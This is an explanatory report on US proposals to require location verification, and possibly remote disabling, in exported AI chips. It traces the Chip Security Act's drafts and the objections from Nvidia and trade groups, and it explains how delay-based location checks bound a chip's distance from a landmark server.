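# Objections to location verification and remote disabling in AI chips

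## What the proposed rules would put in AI chips

Some American lawmakers and researchers want the advanced AI chips that the United States exports to have two features, location verification and remote disabling. Location verification is any method of checking that a chip is in the place named in its export authorisation. Remote disabling means stopping or slowing a chip from a distance. Supporters think both would make export controls harder to evade, particularly those on sales to China. Chipmakers, including Nvidia, the most prominent, object that such features would create security holes, make foreign customers trust them less and be open to abuse. The principal bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, concerns location. Its published drafts since July 2025 include a clause under which nothing in the bill directs the government to require a "kill switch". In early December 2026 the bill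 was close to becoming law.

### AI chips, export controls and smuggling

An AI chip is a processor built to do a very large number of simple calculations at once, which is most of the work of training and running an AI model. Most are graphics processing units, which engineers first developed for video games. Developers install thousands of them in data centres, so a country's supply of chips limits how much advanced AI it can build and run.

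The US government restricts chip exports with the stated aim of keeping advanced computing from the Chinese military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the controls. A company needs a BIS licence to export a covered chip, and the law gives applicants no presumption of approval, according to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). Which chips may be exported changes with policy. The Trump administration has let Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 case by case, but nothing more advanced, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Bloomberg, 4 December 2026).

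Diversion means moving an exported chip to a place or user that its authorisation does not allow. In a typical scheme, a company in a third country orders servers, names a local data centre as their destination and then ships them to China, often through further intermediaries. After export, BIS relies largely on paperwork, tips and occasional visits to learn where the chips went. In March 2026 American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026), the case gave the legislation new urgency.

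Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. A widely cited estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), which Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist wrote for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is so wide that smuggling could be either a minor or a major source of computing power for China, so the median should not be read as a measurement.

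Some Chinese use of American chips involves no diversion. A Chinese company can rent time on chips in an overseas data centre, and those chips would pass any location check because they never move. A separate bill, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions against such remote access.

### Identifying, locating and stopping a chip

The features under discussion differ in how much power they give to someone other than the chip's owner. Remote attestation, which gives the least, lets an outsider check a chip's identity and whether anyone has altered its software, but not where the chip is. The manufacturer places a secret key inside the chip, the chip uses that key to cryptographically sign a statement of its identity and the state of its software, and the outsider checks the signature against a matching public key. A counterfeit without the secret key cannot produce a valid signature.

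Location verification tells an outsider where a chip is. An inspector can check this by visiting a data centre and counting the chips, or it can be checked remotely using a signal from the chip. Delay-based (or ping-based) verification, for example, times a chip's signed reply to a landmark server, which is a trusted server at a known place. The remote method needs attestation to identify the chip, because otherwise the reply could come from any chip. Neither method lets the outsider affect what the chip does.

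Remote disabling provides that control, and it has two main forms. A kill switch stops or slows a chip on command. Under licensed operation, a chip runs only while it holds a valid signed permission, and slows or stops when the permission lapses. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, has planned a separate bill along these lines. If a smuggler cuts the connection, a chip with a kill switch never receives the command and keeps running, whereas a chip under licensed operation eventually stops. But a broken connection can also stop an honest customer's licensed chip. Geofencing, a term that appears in the bill, ties control to location, so the chip works only inside a permitted area.

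Opponents often call all of these features backdoors. A backdoor is access to a system that bypasses its normal protections, usually without its owner's knowledge or consent. In contrast, the manufacturer documents a disclosed feature, the buyer knows about it before paying, outside experts can test it, and it works through the chip's normal protections. By that standard, a published attestation or location function is not a backdoor. A published kill switch is harder to classify because the buyer knows about it but may be unable to refuse it without buying another product. A disclosed feature can still be unsafe, since any added function can give attackers another way to enter or misuse a system.

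### The text of the Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate version (S. 1705) in May 2025. The bill would give companies six months from enactment to put location verification in place, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version (H.R. 3447) on 15 May, with Foster as a Democratic co-sponsor. The two versions were similar. One difference was that the Senate text gave the Defense Department a role in studying further mechanisms, according to *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, a critical commentary from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

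The House text was then substantially redrafted. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft of 15 July 2025, shows the old and new wording together. A clean text followed on 29 August in Huizenga's (2025) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, which offered the bill as an addition to that year's defence bill. It was a discussion draft, with the drafters' queries still in brackets and an unworkable timetable that allowed two years for a study but required the report on its results after one.

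On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version of the bill. The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*, a page on a legislative tracking site, gives the vote as 42–0, but Bloomberg Law reported a voice vote. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post by a writer who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the operative passages of that version at length. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026) offered a revision, dated 28 June, for the next defence bill.

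| | May 2025 | Summer 2025 redraft | Committee text, March 2026 | Revision of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year | One year, with draft rules after 270 days |
| What the mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
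| What triggers a report to BIS | Credible information about a wrong place, a wrong user or tampering | The same | The mechanism's failure to rule out diversion, including evidence of tampering | The same, but Commerce may leave the duty out |
| Study of further mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| Commerce's duty to impose those it finds appropriate | Mandatory | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

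#### Accepted methods

The May 2025 wording required chips to be "outfitted with" mechanisms that implement location verification. The redraft replaced this with "secured by" and listed what counts as a chip security mechanism. Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site qualify. A company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, can instead periodically certify that all the chips are accounted for, provided that the company keeps continuous and secure control of them. The list also includes delay-based verification through a landmark server and any other method that Commerce finds reliable enough. The June 2026 revision lets Commerce accept attestations from other entities that it considers reliable, and allows requirements to vary by region and company.

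Under the bill's text since the summer of 2025, an exporter could in principle comply without adding anything to the chip, if Commerce chose to accept inspections or company attestations. Rehman likewise reads the committee text as a list of options from which Commerce selects. The 2025 redraft and the June revision also include a clause against reading the bill as requiring new location hardware. This suggests that any signal Commerce does want would come from software or firmware (the low-level code that operates a device). How far the chipmakers' security objections apply to the bill therefore depends partly on a choice Commerce has not yet made.

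The non-technical methods also have weaknesses. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a smuggler with notice could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The wording does permit announced visits, but Commerce could still make them random.

#### The duty to report diversion

The 2025 texts required a licence holder to tell BIS promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was somewhere other than the licensed location, had gone to another user or had been tampered with. The committee text is considerably stricter. It requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that no one has illegally diverted the chip, after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism. A company would therefore have to report a chip that stops responding, even if it has no evidence of diversion.

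The later text is looser in another respect, because it addresses diversion to destinations of concern, which the June revision defines as countries under a US arms embargo and any others that Commerce names. A chip that moved without permission between two friendly countries would have triggered the 2025 duty but might not trigger this one. The June revision weakened the duty further by changing one verb, so that the final rule "may include" a reporting requirement. It also required Commerce to seek public comment on who would have to report, and to work out how the rules would apply in countries whose laws restrict data transfers.

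All the House drafts from July 2025 onwards also allow, but do not require, Commerce to keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad.

#### The study of further mechanisms

The original bill ordered Commerce to study more than location. Its list included "workload verification", which means checking what a chip is computing, and ways to modify the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, which comes close to remote disabling. Huizenga's August 2025 text and the June 2026 revision omit both. They still direct Commerce to examine ways of preventing tampering and any other method it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorised use, which is broad enough to let it study disabling. Both texts also require an analysis of whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities, which is the chipmakers' main technical worry.

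#### The clause on kill switches

The clause on remote disabling is a rule of construction, a provision on how to read the rest of the statute. The U.S. House of Representatives' July 2025 draft provides that nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or that undermine its cybersecurity. Huizenga's August 2025 text and June 2026 revision both repeat the clause in substance. The committee voted between the dates of those two texts, so its version very probably contains the clause too.

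The clause's legal effect is limited. The bill does not require a kill switch, so it is wrong to call it a kill-switch mandate, but the clause does not ban kill switches either. If Commerce already has authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute on the subject, to make a kill switch a condition of a licence, the clause leaves that authority in place, and the June revision expressly preserves the department's other enforcement powers. The bill therefore gives chipmakers no guarantee against a future mandate. The June revision also changed the security language to disclaim only mechanisms that would "meaningfully" undermine cybersecurity, which arguably tolerates a small loss of security.

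#### Costs and exemptions

CBO estimated that the committee version would cost BIS about $12 million between 2026 and 2031, mostly for ten additional staff. It also found that the bill's burden on private companies would stay below the legal threshold of $214 million a year, but it counted only a duty on companies without licences to supply information on request. New licence conditions do not count as a mandate under budget law because no exporter is entitled to a licence, so the estimate leaves out what chipmakers would spend on the mechanisms.

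The June revision exempts chips inside the United States, central processors, network switches and products not intended for data centres. It also lets Commerce waive the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress, if they unduly burden American competitiveness and other conditions are met. One of those conditions is that foreign chips outside the rules remain a problem that existing export powers have not solved.

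### Where the bill stands

The bill's sponsors have tried to pass it as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Their attempt in August 2025 failed. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by the Office of Senator Banks, reported that the managers of the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. The Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 to 206 on 22 July, but a Senate vote to open debate had failed on 14 July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

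The three measures regained momentum in November, after the Democrats won control of Congress and as Nvidia's compliance with export controls came under new scrutiny. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, would work to keep the measures in the final bill, and that the Trump administration had engaged with lawmakers without endorsing the measures. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to adopt its location-tracking software.

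Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the talks, reports that on 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the sponsors needed to attach the three bills to the final defence package, and that the bills had changed minimally. As of 4 December the negotiators had not released the package, both chambers still had to pass it, and the president had to sign it. Its wording will determine whether Commerce must create a reporting duty, as in the committee text, or may do so, as in the June revision. If the one-year deadline survives and the bill becomes law in December 2026, the first requirements would be due in December 2027, and those for enhanced mechanisms could come as late as the end of 2030.

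## The chipmakers' case against mandated tracking and kill switches

Chipmakers and their allies object to different things. Nvidia criticizes kill switches and hidden access in its best-known statement. The trade associations mainly oppose a legal requirement to track chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a nonprofit with links to chipmakers, argues that location verification would make chips less secure.

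### Nvidia's argument against backdoors and kill switches

The fullest statement of the objection to remote disabling is *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, an August 2025 blog post by Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber. Chinese regulators had recently summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in one of its chips. Reber addresses proposals for built-in controls that could disable a graphics processor without its user's knowledge and consent. He denies that Nvidia's chips contain such controls and argues that they never should.

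He first argues that a control that could stop Nvidia's processors could also stop equipment on which lives depend. The processors run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems, traffic management and self-driving cars. Much of that equipment falls outside the Chip Security Act, whose June 2026 revision exempts products not intended for data centres.

Reber's central premise is that a single point of control is also a single point of failure. Engineers normally protect a system with several layers of safeguards, called defence in depth, so that an attacker who defeats one still faces the others. A kill switch bypasses those layers because it is meant to stop the chip whatever state the other safeguards are in. The chip checks only whether a command carries a valid signature, not who sent it. Anyone who stole the signing key, or found a flaw in the part of the chip that checks signatures,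 could therefore stop every chip that accepts the command. Reber does not spell out these steps, but they are the strongest form of his claim.

Reber also calls a hardwired kill switch "a permanent flaw beyond user control". A manufacturer can correct faulty software with an update, but it cannot rewire chips that customers have already installed. Reber cites Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in central processors that researchers disclosed in 2018, as an example of governments and companies working together to remove a danger. But vendors could only reduce the risk with software and firmware updates, which often slowed the processors, and they needed new chip designs to remove the underlying weakness. The objection about permanence applies less to a location check that runs in software or firmware, which the manufacturer can update.

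Reber also argues that others will exploit access built for one party. He calls backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and says no secret backdoor is a good one. He cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. He adds that established law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities rather than create them, but he does not name the law.

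The last premise concerns consent. Some supporters of remote disabling compare it to the smartphone features that let owners find a lost phone or erase its data. Reber replies that the phone's owner chooses and controls those features. He likens a mandated kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, in case the dealer decides that the buyer should not be driving. The comparison concerns abuse more than hacking, since the danger comes from the dealer, who is supposed to have the remote. Nvidia supports software for diagnostics, performance monitoring and patching if the user knows about it and consents.

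### How far Nvidia's argument covers tracking

Reber does not mention location verification, remote attestation or the Chip Security Act. By his test, tracking software would be acceptable if customers knew about it and could refuse it. A compulsory location check would fail the second condition even if it were disclosed.

Delay-based verification needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor, according to *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an article from the AI policy news site Transformer. The article suggests that Nvidia treats tracking and backdoors as one problem because both could make overseas customers distrust its chips and so reduce its market share. This is an outside interpretation, as Nvidia did not respond to the site's questions, but it would explain why the company had declined to endorse the bill despite saying little against location checks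 themselves.

Nvidia has since made tracking software compulsory for some customers. The requirement, announced on 30 November, applies to neoclouds (cloud companies that mainly rent out computing for AI) outside the United States, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). It will let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during BIS inspections. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool, Fleet Intelligence, uses an open-source program that collects data from servers without changing anything on them and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for failing to comply.

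Nvidia's tracking software is no longer optional for those customers. The company can still distinguish it from what Reber condemned, because the software only reads data and cannot stop a chip, and because the requirement comes from a supplier's terms of sale rather than a government mandate.

### The trade associations' case against a mandate

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposes the Chip Security Act outright. Isaacs (2025), the association's vice president of government affairs, testified to the Senate Finance Committee that it represents 99 per cent of the American chip industry by revenue and nearly two-thirds of foreign chip firms.

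John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, rejected "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (3 March 2026). He warned that rushing complex, costly and unproven features into law could undermine global trust in American chips and hamper exports of the AI products that depend on them. He offered to explore with Congress other ways to address chip diversion but did not name any.

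Neuffer's phrase "potentially infeasible" is a weaker claim than "infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster has since said Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement the measures. Neuffer objects specifically to on-chip mechanisms, but the redrafted bill would let the Commerce Department accept audits or company certifications. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved three weeks after his statement calls for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment, in a passage Rehman quotes. His objection is therefore strongest against a rule that would make every exporter add an untested signal to its chips by a fixed date.

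#### Practical obstacles

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a 2025 commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the practical difficulties in more detail. AI chips have no internet connection of their own, and many data centres limit or block outside connections for security. Large cloud companies also rarely run all their chips at once, so a missing signal does not prove diversion. Under the committee's stricter reporting duty, a company might therefore have to investigate large numbers of idle chips and report those whose location it could not confirm in time.

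CSIS notes that major changes to a chip's design and manufacture typically take two to three years. Even the one-year deadline in the later drafts would be too short for new hardware, though it might be enough for a firmware update. Delay-based verification also requires a network of trusted servers, which did not yet exist.

In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association, the technology trade group TechNet and others asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation, Transformer reported. CSIS recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, lead such a review, partly so that lawmakers do not have to rely on vendors' assurances about their own products.

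#### Trust and widening control

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members range from hardware makers to cloud and AI companies, makes the commercial argument most fully in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. He accepts that companies may have valid commercial reasons to verify where chips are, but he objects to a government mandate, which he thinks would give foreign buyers the impression that Washington was tightening its control over American AI products.

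Flynn calls allies' worries about the security and privacy of American technology unfounded, but he argues that they already affect purchases. Some countries are seeking open-source replacements for American software, and others have banned certain American products from government use. He predicts that if the bill passed, Chinese companies would market their own products as "tracking-free". Even if the location check were perfectly secure, American companies could lose sales if buyers disliked the US government's role in it.

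Flynn also fears that tracking would lead to closer surveillance. The version of the bill he criticises raised the possibility of workload verification, which he thinks could require companies to tell the government what tasks customers run on American chips. The June 2026 revision no longer mentions workload verification but does not rule it out.

#### Whether diversion justifies a mandate

Both Flynn and CSIS would rather give BIS more money and staff. Their case is easier to make if diversion is a small problem, as Nvidia has repeatedly maintained. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, according to Transformer. By October 2026 the company no longer denied it, but in a statement described the diversion that authorities and journalists had uncovered as insignificant compared with the computing capacity China already has, according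 to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Grunewald and Fist's estimate of smuggling in 2024 is too uncertain to settle the dispute.

### The argument that location verification adds vulnerabilities

Luke O'Grady makes the most direct security case against tracking in a commentary for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law on the bill as introduced. He argues that because manufacturers would sell the same chips in the United States and allied countries, an attacker who found a flaw in the tracking function might learn the location of chips in sensitive military, government and infrastructure systems. The June 2026 revision exempts chips inside the United States, but the risk would remain if manufacturers shipped one design everywhere and left the function active.

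O'Grady worries more that an attacker could use the mechanism to disrupt or disable the chip. He relies partly on the original bill's study of ways to modify smuggled chips, which he treats as a step towards a kill switch. He also cites a 2024 proposal for licensed operation from RAND, a research organisation. He thinks an attacker who exploited such a system could disable American chips on a vast scale and shut down the systems around them. People could die if hospitals or safety equipment had no adequate backup. Old chips would add to the danger because they could remain vulnerable long after manufacturers had improved the mechanism in newer ones.

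For location alone, this argument rests on the general risk of adding any function to a chip. O'Grady does not identify a vulnerability in any existing location function or describe an attack on one, so his commentary gives a reason to expect some added risk but does not indicate how much.

O'Grady also doubts that tracking would work. Smugglers could fake a location that the device reports or that an observer infers from the network's layout, and he considers delay-based methods complex and often unreliable for pinpointing a chip. Even an accurate location might reveal little about who is using the chip. A chip in Singapore could belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud service, or to a Chinese shell company training an AI model. He expects the mechanisms to need extra components, power and processing, which would slow AI development slightly on each chip and noticeably across a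 large data centre.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues and similar associations. Its coordinator, Ari Schwartz, is also a managing director at the law firm Venable, according to the Center's *Board Members* page. The board includes executives from Cisco and the security company Zscaler, a former associate general counsel of Intel, and academics. The Center hosts industry coalitions, including the Network Resilience Coalition, whose founding members include the chipmakers Intel and Broadcom, according to Intelligent CIO's *New coalition launches to address network infrastructure threats*. The Center's *Our Mission* page lists no funders, so it is unclear how much chipmakers contribute to its work.

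### The positions of AMD and Intel

Nvidia and its American competitors AMD and Intel had neither openly opposed nor endorsed the bill when CSIS described the industry's position in 2025. CSIS attributed their caution less to the technical cost than to the fear that foreign customers would see their chips as instruments of American regulation. Each of the three earns far more than 1 per cent of the American industry's revenue, so AMD and Intel almost certainly belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association too. The association's opposition does not show that either company shares every objection.

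Nvidia's position had shifted by the end of November 2026. Alongside the new requirement for neoclouds, it signalled that it might support government limits on exports of advanced chips to American adversaries, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. That falls short of endorsing a legal duty to track chips.

### Security researchers with no chips to sell

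Opposition to mandated access also comes from outside industry. In 2015 fifteen computer scientists and security specialists, most of them academics, published *Keys Under Doormats*, a paper against proposals to guarantee law enforcement access to encrypted data. The group included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two pioneers of modern cryptography, and the security writer Bruce Schneier. *Keys Under Doormats* argued that guaranteed access would make systems more complex and therefore more prone to flaws, and that whoever held the access keys would become a target for attackers.

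This reasoning applies readily to remote disabling, because one stolen signing key could stop many chips. It applies less directly to a location check, which gives nobody access to a customer's data or control over the chip, although attackers could still target the added code and any central record of locations. The paper predates the debate about tracking AI chips, so it cannot be taken as its authors' view of location verification.

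### Where each objection applies

The table shows which objections apply to each of the three features. CSIS describes the connection problem in location checks, but the same problem applies equally to remote attestation.

| Objection | Remote attestation | Location verification | Remote disabling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | No specific objection | Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law: attackers could steal location data or use the mechanism to break in | Nvidia: a single point of failure and a permanent flaw |
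| Trust | No specific objection | ITI: a mandate would suggest US government control | Nvidia: it would damage trust in American technology |
| Abuse | No specific objection | ITI: companies might also have to report what customers compute | Nvidia: an outsider could stop a chip against its owner's wishes |
| Feasibility | CSIS: isolated data centres may be unable to reply | Semiconductor Industry Association: untested and potentially infeasible | Semiconductor Industry Association: only its general doubt about on-chip mechanisms |

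## The case for location verification that reveals little else

Much of the chipmakers' criticism of location verification is that it might become a way into the chip, a record of what customers compute, or a first step towards a kill switch. Supporters of a narrower scheme answer that a check only needs to establish whether a chip is still in the region named in its export licence. The check can leave the chip running whatever the result, and it needs no information about the owner's work.

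The case for location verification starts from how little the US government can find out about chips after export. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*, a commentary in favour of the bill, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security had a single export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia in 2025, and that end-use inspections had historically covered less than 1 per cent of goods. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whom Tavenner interviewed, cautions that such estimates rest on the diversion investigators have detected.

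Both conservative groups and AI safety organisations support location checks. In *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Dorsey (2026) recommends making them standard practice. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, campaigns for the Chip Security Act and rejects the comparison with the Clipper chip.

Some supporters also expect better checks to let American companies sell more chips. In 2024 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published an early technical study, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which argues that the technology could reduce the need for export bans or licence requirements covering whole countries. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that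 with verification "you can have your cake and eat it too". This argument responds to the claim that tracking would reduce American companies' sales, but it assumes that Washington would relax its rules in return, which a location check does not oblige it to do.

### From a reply time to a distance

IAPS considers delay-based verification the most promising method. One check has four steps:

1. A landmark server generates a random number, sends it to the chip as a challenge and starts a clock.
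2. The chip signs the number with its built-in secret key and sends the signed reply back.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's public key.
4. The server's operator converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Because the number is random, the chip cannot prepare its reply before the challenge arrives. The signature ties the reply to one chip, so a machine nearer the server cannot answer in its place unless someone has copied the chip's key. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that attackers with physical access might manage to do this.

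The conversion relies on a physical limit. During the round trip the signal travels to the chip and back, so it covers at least twice the distance between server and chip. It cannot cover more ground than its speed multiplied by the elapsed time. Therefore:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The result is the chip's maximum distance from the server, so the chip could be anywhere within that radius. Erich Grunewald, who worked on the widely cited smuggling estimate, told Transformer that the check rules out a chip being further away without revealing exactly where it is.

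#### A worked example

Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Kuala Lumpur, and the nearest landmark server is in Singapore, about 315 km away. The server sends a challenge and receives a valid reply 8 milliseconds later. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip lies within 200 × 8 ÷ 2 = 800 km of the server.

Part of the route might run over a radio link, which is faster than fibre. The safest assumption is therefore the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per ms, because no signal can exceed it. That gives a radius of 300 × 8 ÷ 2 = 1,200 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A reply from there would take about 20 ms through fibre and about 13 ms at the speed of light in a vacuum, so the chip cannot be in Hainan on either assumption.

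The same reply could come from a chip in Kuala Lumpur, elsewhere in Malaysia, in Singapore or in much of Sumatra. An operator can narrow the area by using several landmark servers, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes. Each server yields a circle, and the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

#### Why delay can only make a chip look further away

A direct round trip between Singapore and Kuala Lumpur would take only about 3 ms in fibre. The rest of the 8 ms comes from indirect cable routes, network equipment and the time the chip takes to compute the signature. The formula treats the whole 8 ms as travel time, so each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the radius at fibre speed, or 150 km at the speed of light in a vacuum.

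If the chip needed 6 ms more to sign, the reply would take 14 ms. The radius would grow to 1,400 km at fibre speed and 2,100 km at vacuum speed. On the most cautious assumption, vacuum speed, the check could no longer exclude Hainan. The operator could subtract the usual signing time, but this is safe only if nobody can produce the signature faster than expected. Alternatively, the chip can leave the slow signature out of the timed part. It first commits to a secret value. While the clock runs, it combines that value with the challenge in a single quick operation, and afterwards it signs a record of the whole exchange.

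If a smuggler holds back the reply or sends it through extra machines, that also adds time and enlarges the circle. Delay can make a chip in Hainan look as if it were in Europe, but not as if it were in Kuala Lumpur. Because delay cannot help a smuggled chip pass the check, the error it causes is a false alarm, in which a congested network makes a properly located chip fail. The operator can investigate by repeating the test at a quieter time.

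To make a chip look nearer than it is, a smuggler would need a faster connection than the operator had assumed. IAPS warns about dark fibre, cable that a network owner has laid but is not using. A smuggler who leased it could avoid the congestion and detours that slow ordinary internet traffic. But light in it would still travel at about 200 km per ms, so dark fibre does not defeat a limit based on the speed of light.

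A distance limit based on typical network speeds is tighter than one based on physics, but less secure. Suppose ordinary traffic in the region covers only 100 km per ms once detours are included. An operator who relied on that figure would conclude from the 8 ms reply that the chip was within 400 km, but a smuggler with a straight private line could pass from up to 800 km away.

#### How much precision export controls need

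IAPS estimates that delay-based methods are precise to roughly 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. It says a chip with a satellite receiver could report its position to within about 3 to 100 metres, but that signals may not reach the inside of a data centre and that equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Methods based on nearby phone masts or wireless routers are accurate to between 50 and 500 metres in most urban areas, but they typically require an antenna on the chip and rely on insecure infrastructure. IAPS thinks the satellite, phone-mast and router methods would be enough for a company that greatly fears being caught, but not for anyone with a moderate or strong incentive to cheat.

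It also distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from showing that a chip is not in a restricted country. Several technical questions about worldwide location remain open, but IAPS thinks the narrower anti-smuggling check is probably worth adding as soon as possible. The worked example shows why, since a radius of 1,200 km answers the question about Hainan even though it would be useless for finding a building.

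The check is harder near the border of a country that must be excluded. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from the nearest point on the Chinese border. To exclude China with one server in Hanoi, the operator would need a reply, including the time to sign it, within about 1.4 ms at fibre speed or 0.9 ms at vacuum speed. Servers in other cities would help little unless their circles cut off the Chinese side of the border. The CAIS Action Fund's example of confirming that a chip "remains within a 50-mile radius" (about 80 km) is similarly demanding, because a single server would need the complete reply within 0.8 ms at fibre speed. A check by country or region is a more realistic standard for most sites.

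### What the owner, the chipmaker and the government learn

IAPS says the mechanisms it studied would not allow "invasive, unilateral monitoring". Instead, the owner would use them to make a claim about a chip's approximate location that others could verify. This is a fair description of the basic exchange, because the owner has to connect the chip and let it reply. It is less accurate if a licence requires a reply, because the owner can then refuse only by breaking the licence.

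How much a location check reveals depends mostly on what its operator records. The table compares a minimal system with what existing products or proposed rules could add to it.

| Party | Minimal check | Possible additions |
|---|---|---|
| Chip's owner | When each chip answered and whether it passed | The measured delays and distances |
| Chipmaker | The chip's identity, the state of its software and whether it passed | Power use, temperature and system configuration |
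| US government | Which chips a company has reported as possibly diverted | A register of every chip's location and current user |

If the chipmaker runs the landmark servers, it also receives each reply's time and network address. An address can identify the owner's internet provider and often the owner's city, so it may reveal more than a delay does. The chipmaker can keep less of this information by checking whether each reply arrived within the region's time limit, recording only a yes or a no, and deleting the rest.

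An independent auditor could also run the servers, so that neither the chipmaker nor the government received the raw measurements. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) lists BIS, the exporting company and accredited third parties among those who could carry out verification. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors.

#### Keeping workload data out

A challenge and a signed reply contain nothing about the chip's calculations. The landmark server needs the chip's identity, evidence that nobody has altered its software, and the time of the reply. It does not need access to the chip's memory, the customer's data or a list of running programs. A rule could therefore forbid the operator from collecting workload data, and the location check would be no less accurate.

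The CAIS Action Fund argues that a location check is less intrusive than what data centres already do. Operators track each processor's power use and temperature, and Nvidia promotes this monitoring to its customers. Patterns in power use could reveal when a company is training a model, which a location check could not. The comparison is sound for the type of data, but it leaves out who receives it. An operator that monitors its own machines keeps the readings, whereas a location check must give some information to an outsider.

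#### Keeping the records with companies

The CAIS Action Fund also says the government would receive no live data. Companies would hold the location records and notify the authorities only if they obtained credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That matches the 2025 drafts of the Chip Security Act, but under the stricter reporting duty in the committee text, companies would also have to report some chips that were merely offline.

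The House drafts would also let Commerce keep its own register of chips abroad. IAPS expects that combining location checks with a central list of chips, their buyers and their approved sites would make large-scale faking impractical for almost anyone except a state. The government could compare the result of a chip's location check with its recorded destination, and notice when two supposedly separate buyers presented the same chip. But the register would hold in one place much of the information that a minimal design is meant to keep dispersed, so some of the gain in enforcement would come from giving up privacy.

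#### Sites without a connection

The CAIS Action Fund points out that air-gapped data centres, which their operators keep disconnected from outside networks, could comply through the on-site audits that the bill allows. An audit lets the owner stay offline, but it is not necessarily more private. An inspector who walks through a data centre may see how many machines it contains, how they are arranged and which other suppliers the owner uses, none of which a signed reply reveals.

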